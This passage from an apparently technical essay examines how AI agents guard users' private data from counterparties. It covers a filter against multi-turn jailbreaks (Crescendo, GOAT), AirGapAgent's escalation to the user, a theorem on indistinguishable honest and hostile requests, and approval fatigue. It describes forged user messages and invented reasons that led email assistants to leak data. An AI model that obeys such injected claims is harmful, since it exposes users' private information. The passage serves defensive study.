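The intermediate terms cancel, so $C_t$ measures how far the conversation has moved since the start, regardless of the path it took. A series of small, harmless-looking steps can therefore trigger an alarm.

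On the CMPL insurance scenario, the filter caught every attack within three turns and let the agent complete its honest tasks. It added about 63 microseconds per turn, compared with 2.8 seconds for the firewalls. It did less well on attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless questions. Its accuracy on these rose above 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. These attacks were aimed at many kinds of harmful content, so they don't directly test whether the filter can stop someone from piecing together one person's diagnosis.

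Das and Fioretto also ran live attackers that adapted to the agent's replies and used methods absent from the training data. With a suitable threshold, the filter flagged every conversation from two of these methods, Crescendo and GOAT, within five turns. But the attackers were trying to get past the agent, and none of them knew about the filter or received its scores. Nobody has shown how well the filter works against an attacker who searches for wording that keeps $C_t$ low. The insurance tests also used only a few dozen conversations.

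The filter needs access to the model's activations, which a developer who rents a model through an online service usually lacks. It must also be retrained for each context. The directions that Das and Fioretto found for the insurance and interview-scheduling scenarios were almost unrelated, although both scenarios involve private data. The filter also depends on the agent knowing who it is talking to. The insurance classifier learns which questions are improper from an insurer, so a counterparty that poses as the patient's doctor changes the standard by which its questions should be judged.

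## Asking the user, and the limit on any release policy

A restaurant with steps at its entrance has a good reason to ask whether anyone in the party uses a wheelchair. But if the user said only "book me a table for Friday", a minimizer that selected the data beforehand had no reason to include mobility needs. If the agent refuses to answer, a guest may arrive and be unable to get in. If the system instead releases data whenever a counterparty gives a good reason, attackers will invent convincing ones. An air-gapped minimizer cannot distinguish the restaurant's question from an attacker's, because it never receives the question.

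### How AirGapAgent passes a request to the user

AirGapAgent leaves such cases to the user. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this request escalation and give the example of a doctor who needs lifestyle information that the task did not mention. When the agent lacks the requested item, either the agent or the counterparty can ask the user, who judges whether the request is benign or malicious. If the user approves, the system adds the item to the privacy directive, $d$:

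$$\text{before: } A_d(q, t, U_{min}) = \varnothing \text{ if } u(q) \notin U_{min} \qquad \text{after approval: } A_{d+u(q)}(q, t, U) = u(q)$$

Here $u(q)$ is the item that question $q$ asks for. Each approval covers one item, and Bagdasarian and colleagues leave approvals for whole categories of data, such as all health information, to later work. The formula doesn't specify how long the change lasts. The minimizer also reads the directive, so a permanent change could release the same item in later tasks. Limiting each approval to one counterparty and one task is safer.

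Escalation gives the attacker's story a new target. The counterparty's question now reaches a person who can release anything in $U$. Let $e$ be the share of hostile requests that the user approves. If the attacker asks for every private item, and the agent escalates whatever it doesn't have, the share that leaks becomes

$$L = r \times s + (1 - r) \times e$$

The first term is the leak rate without escalation. The second term covers items that the minimizer correctly withheld, so $r$ no longer limits the total. For Gemini Ultra's minimizer, the first term was about 7%. If users approved only one hostile request in ten, the total would rise to about 16%. That minimizer never released the medication list when the list was private, so for that item $r$ is zero and the attacker's success rate is $e$.

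Escalation can also leak information through its timing. Suppose the system checks the user data store for a mobility record and consults the user only if it finds one. The restaurant can then infer from the pause that a record exists. The system should therefore decide whether to escalate based on the information requested, regardless of what the store contains.

### When honest and hostile requests look the same

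Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, whose email-assistant experiments showed how well forged permissions work, also prove a limit on any rule for releasing data. For example, a restaurant might send the same message in two situations. In the honest one, $w^+$, the restaurant has steps at its entrance, and telling it about a wheelchair is appropriate. In the hostile one, $w^-$, there are no steps, and the restaurant collects health details to sell.

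Let $O(w)$ be everything the system can observe in situation $w$, including verified facts, unverified claims, the conversation history and its own memory. The system cannot distinguish $w^+$ from $w^-$ if $O(w^+) = O(w^-)$. The theorem also requires the hostile situation to be feasible, meaning that the attacker can produce the unverified claims using only the inputs it controls, without contradicting anything the system has verified.

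A release policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of releasing the item for each possible observation. For any such pair of situations and any policy,

$$\underbrace{\pi(O(w^-))}_{\text{release in the hostile situation}} + \underbrace{1 - \pi(O(w^+))}_{\text{refuse in the honest situation}} = 1$$

Both situations produce the same observation, so the policy releases the item with the same probability, $p$, in both. It therefore makes the first error with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1 - p$, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

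At least one of the two errors must then have a probability of one half or more. A policy that refuses 90% of these hostile requests also refuses 90% of the identical honest ones. A more capable model can do better only if it finds a difference in what it observes.

This limit also applies to the air gap, because the minimizer reads the same input whether the restaurant is honest or hostile. If it withholds mobility needs, $p$ is zero and neither kind of restaurant gets them.

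The theorem does not prove that such pairs exist in every deployment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that whether a deployment has them depends on what the system can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. The theorem also takes the norm as given, so it cannot settle whether a restaurant should ever receive health data. Separately from the theorem, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that the ambiguity will become more common as agents grow more autonomous, because attackers can keep inventing new contexts while each kind of check covers only some claims. That seems right for open-ended errands, but a service that deals only with registered clinics, over authenticated channels and with fixed forms, might face very few such pairs.

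### When releasing is worth the risk

The theorem says nothing about which error is worse or how often hostile requests occur. Let $h$ be the share of hostile requests among those that look identical, $C_L$ the cost of a leak and $C_R$ the cost of a wrong refusal. Always releasing costs $h\,C_L$ per request on average, and always refusing costs $(1-h)\,C_R$. Releasing is cheaper when

$$h < \frac{C_R}{C_L + C_R}$$

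Suppose a kitchen with grapefruit on the menu asks for a guest's medications, and a leak would do 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Releasing the list does less harm on average than refusing only if fewer than 1 in 21 such requests, about 4.8%, are hostile. If 30 out of 1,000 are hostile, releasing every time does as much harm as 600 wrong refusals, while refusing every time results in 970. If 100 are hostile, the figures are 2,000 and 900, so the system should refuse. Releasing at random doesn't help, because the average harm falls between the two.

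The threshold depends on the item. Wrongly refusing to share that a guest uses a wheelchair could leave the guest outside, so a leak might do only twice as much harm as a wrong refusal. Releasing the information would then be worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of the requests were hostile.

In practice, nobody knows $h$ precisely, and it can change in response to the policy. For example, if a system releases medication lists to kitchens that mention grapefruit, attackers have a reason to mention it too.

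### What verification can expose

The theorem no longer applies once the system observes something that differs between the two situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention three ways to get such an observation: cryptographic proof of who sent a message, checks against external records, and asking the user. The table shows what each could do about some typical false claims.

| False claim | Authenticated sender | Trusted records | User's own knowledge |
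|---|---|---|---|
| "We are your doctor's clinic" | Exposes an impostor | Expose it if the clinic's real address is on file | May expose it |
| A forged earlier message from the user | Exposes it if the user's real messages carry signatures | Expose it if the system logs what the user sends | Usually exposes it |
| "The user has already agreed" | Doesn't expose a lie by a genuine sender | Expose it if the system logs every approval | Usually exposes it |
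| "Health rules require this" | Doesn't expose it | Expose it if the rules are public | Rarely exposes it |
| "Our entrance has steps" | Doesn't expose it | May expose it, for example through an accessibility listing | Exposes it only if the user knows the place |
| "We will delete this afterwards" | Doesn't expose it | Can't expose it in advance | Can't expose it |

Authentication would have stopped the forged user messages that deceived the email assistants. In one variant, the attacker dated the forged message after a restriction that the user had set, so that the user seemed to have changed their mind. A signature that also covers the date would expose this. But authentication would not stop a restaurant from proving its identity and then lying about its kitchen.

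A record's reliability depends on who can write to it. A log that only the user's approvals can change is good evidence, but a mailbox is poor evidence and a poor input for a minimizer, because strangers can add to it. If the user might have agreed by phone, a missing record is also weak evidence that they didn't agree.

An imperfect check can still change the right decision. Suppose 10% of requests for medications are hostile, and a check exposes 70% of those without rejecting any honest ones. Of the requests that pass, 3.2% are hostile, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so releasing becomes worthwhile. It stays worthwhile only until attackers switch to claims that the check doesn't cover.

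The user is the only source for some facts, such as whether they consented or whether anyone in the party uses a wheelchair, but knows much less about the restaurant's entrance or its intentions. Escalation works best when the question is about something the user knows. A request such as "The kitchen needs your medications. Approve?" instead requires the user to judge the restaurant's honesty.

### How well people judge such requests

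No published study appears to have measured how often users approve an attacker's request for data that a minimizer withheld. The closest evidence is about people who supervise agents, and much of it is discouraging.

In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) had 300 people write a message, such as an update to colleagues, and then compare it with an agent's version that disclosed more. The participants' own drafts contained 15.7% of the disclosures they later rated as harmful. After they chose between the drafts, the figure rose to 38.4%, or 55.0% counting people who found both drafts good. Only 28.3% chose their own draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. The researchers didn't mention privacy until after the choice, so the study shows what people overlook when nothing alerts them. An escalation request at least makes it clear that data is at stake.

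Warnings don't solve the problem, however. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people which data an assistant could share for various tasks. Every question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data, and some of the requested data was unnecessary. Participants agreed to share this unnecessary data about 38% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, and about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary. The comparison is based on people's own beliefs, so it doesn't prove that a false reason causes the difference, but an attacker tries to create that same mistaken belief.

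Participants also withheld data that the task needed, including their social security number in about 46% of such cases and a child's name in 65%. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to deliberate caution about sensitive data. That caution should make a medication list harder to obtain than an ordinary fact, though some tasks would fail as a result.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The table shows how often people approved some of these seven actions when the system asked.

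| Action beyond the task | Asked about every action (%) | Asked because of their own "ask" rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Read bank transactions | 35.3 | 65.2 |
| Read private messages | 35.3 | 73.9 |
| All seven actions | 40.3 | 66.8 |

The people in the last column had set rules in advance for kinds of action, such as accessing private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most decisions until the action already had a plausible purpose. The columns aren't directly comparable, because people who chose "never" for private data don't appear in the second column, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules. People also had nothing real at stake, which may have made them more careless.

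Yan's figures can extend the cost example. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those beyond the task and refused 5.9% of those the task required. If they judged hostile and honest requests for data equally well, and a leak cost 20 times as much as a wrong refusal, the cost of asking them would be

$$20 \times 0.403 \times h + 0.059 \times (1 - h)$$

Asking then has the lowest expected loss when between about 0.5% and 10.5% of requests are hostile. The system should release the data below that range and refuse above it. The range is illustrative, and it narrows if interrupting the user also counts as a loss. Still, it shows that fallible users can be worth consulting, and that the system should never pass them a request that is probably hostile.

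Users may also find an attacker's request harder to judge than an agent's own excess. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) tested planted actions that resembled legitimate steps. Its human participants approved between 68.5% and 77.1% of them, but there were only three participants, too few for the rates to be informative. A more useful finding is that agents often noticed something suspicious and asked the user, then dropped their doubts when the user said yes.

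#### Approval fatigue

Users become less attentive the more often a system asks for their approval, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused that command 13.6% of the time overall, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

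The company used these results to justify replacing prompts with the automated check, and shell commands are harder to read than a question about medications. The decline over a session probably applies here better than the percentages do. A hostile restaurant could exploit that decline by asking several harmless questions that need the user's approval before asking for the medication list, so the system should limit how many of one counterparty's requests it passes to the user.

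An automated reviewer would relieve the user, but the same theorem applies when it decides whether to release data. It can recognise a dangerous command from the command itself, but a question about medications may be identical in the honest and hostile cases. Users may also not know what the reviewer does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often forced users to choose between frequent prompts and automated review with little transparency or control.

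Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answer. Wu and colleagues' model predicted people's permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. The study draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. A system that learned from approvals given out of fatigue would keep making the same mistakes without asking.

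### What an approval request should show

An approval request should give the user the facts that could change the decision. The table shows one for the wheelchair question.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | The restaurant you chose, writing from the address on its website |
| What it wants to know | Whether anyone in your party uses a wheelchair |
| The reason and who supplied it | The restaurant says its entrance has steps. We have not checked this. |
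| Connection to the task | You did not mention this when you asked for a table |
| A less detailed answer | "We need step-free access" |
| If you refuse | The agent will continue without this information |
| What approval covers | This answer, for this booking only. You cannot take it back once sent. |

People are more willing to agree when they are given any reason, so it matters where the reason comes from. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of permission requests in mobile apps, cites research in which users were 12% more likely to grant a permission when they saw a reason. App developers write these reasons themselves, and other research found misleading or vague wording in iPhone prompts about tracking. An agent's approval request has the same weakness if the user's own assistant presents the restaurant's reason as its own.

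The agent therefore shouldn't write the request in its own words. In the email experiments, Claude read a forged message and described its contents as something the user had "explicitly stated". A deceived agent could likewise turn "the restaurant claims" into "the restaurant needs". An ordinary program can instead fill in the sender, the item and the result of any checks, and label the reason as the counterparty's claim. Quoting that claim in full would expose the user to its persuasive wording, so a short category such as "accessibility" may be better, with the original message available on request.

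Yi and colleagues found that information about whether the person had consented improved their models' judgments, but neutral background details barely helped. Most of the missing details concerned the transmission principle. Consent information also helped the six researchers when they labelled scenarios themselves. Adding that the person had consented removed all disagreement about the cases where sharing was appropriate, although only about ten scenarios tested this.

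Yi and colleagues assumed that nobody would lie about such details. An attacker who could insert a false statement of consent into an approval request might make everyone agree on the wrong answer. The request should therefore include a statement of consent only if that statement comes from the user or from a log that outsiders can't change.

The request should also describe what will happen in terms the user understands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files to prompts that showed a command instead of its effect, and concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. A request to release data should show the actual text that would leave the system, because "Share health information?" could refer to a need for step-free access or an entire medical history.

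Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. Someone who refuses to tell a restaurant what medications they take may want to refuse all further questions about their health from that restaurant. If the system records only that one refusal, the restaurant can keep rewording the question until the user gets tired and says yes.

A system can also ask some questions before the counterparty has said anything. When the user requests a table, it could ask whether to tell the restaurant about any access needs. The user then decides before hearing the counterparty's story, and the answer becomes part of the task that the minimizer reads. Users may also consider requests more carefully at this stage. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests,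 though plans may contain more to object to. Early questions can't cover every need, and too many would bring back the fatigue they are meant to avoid.
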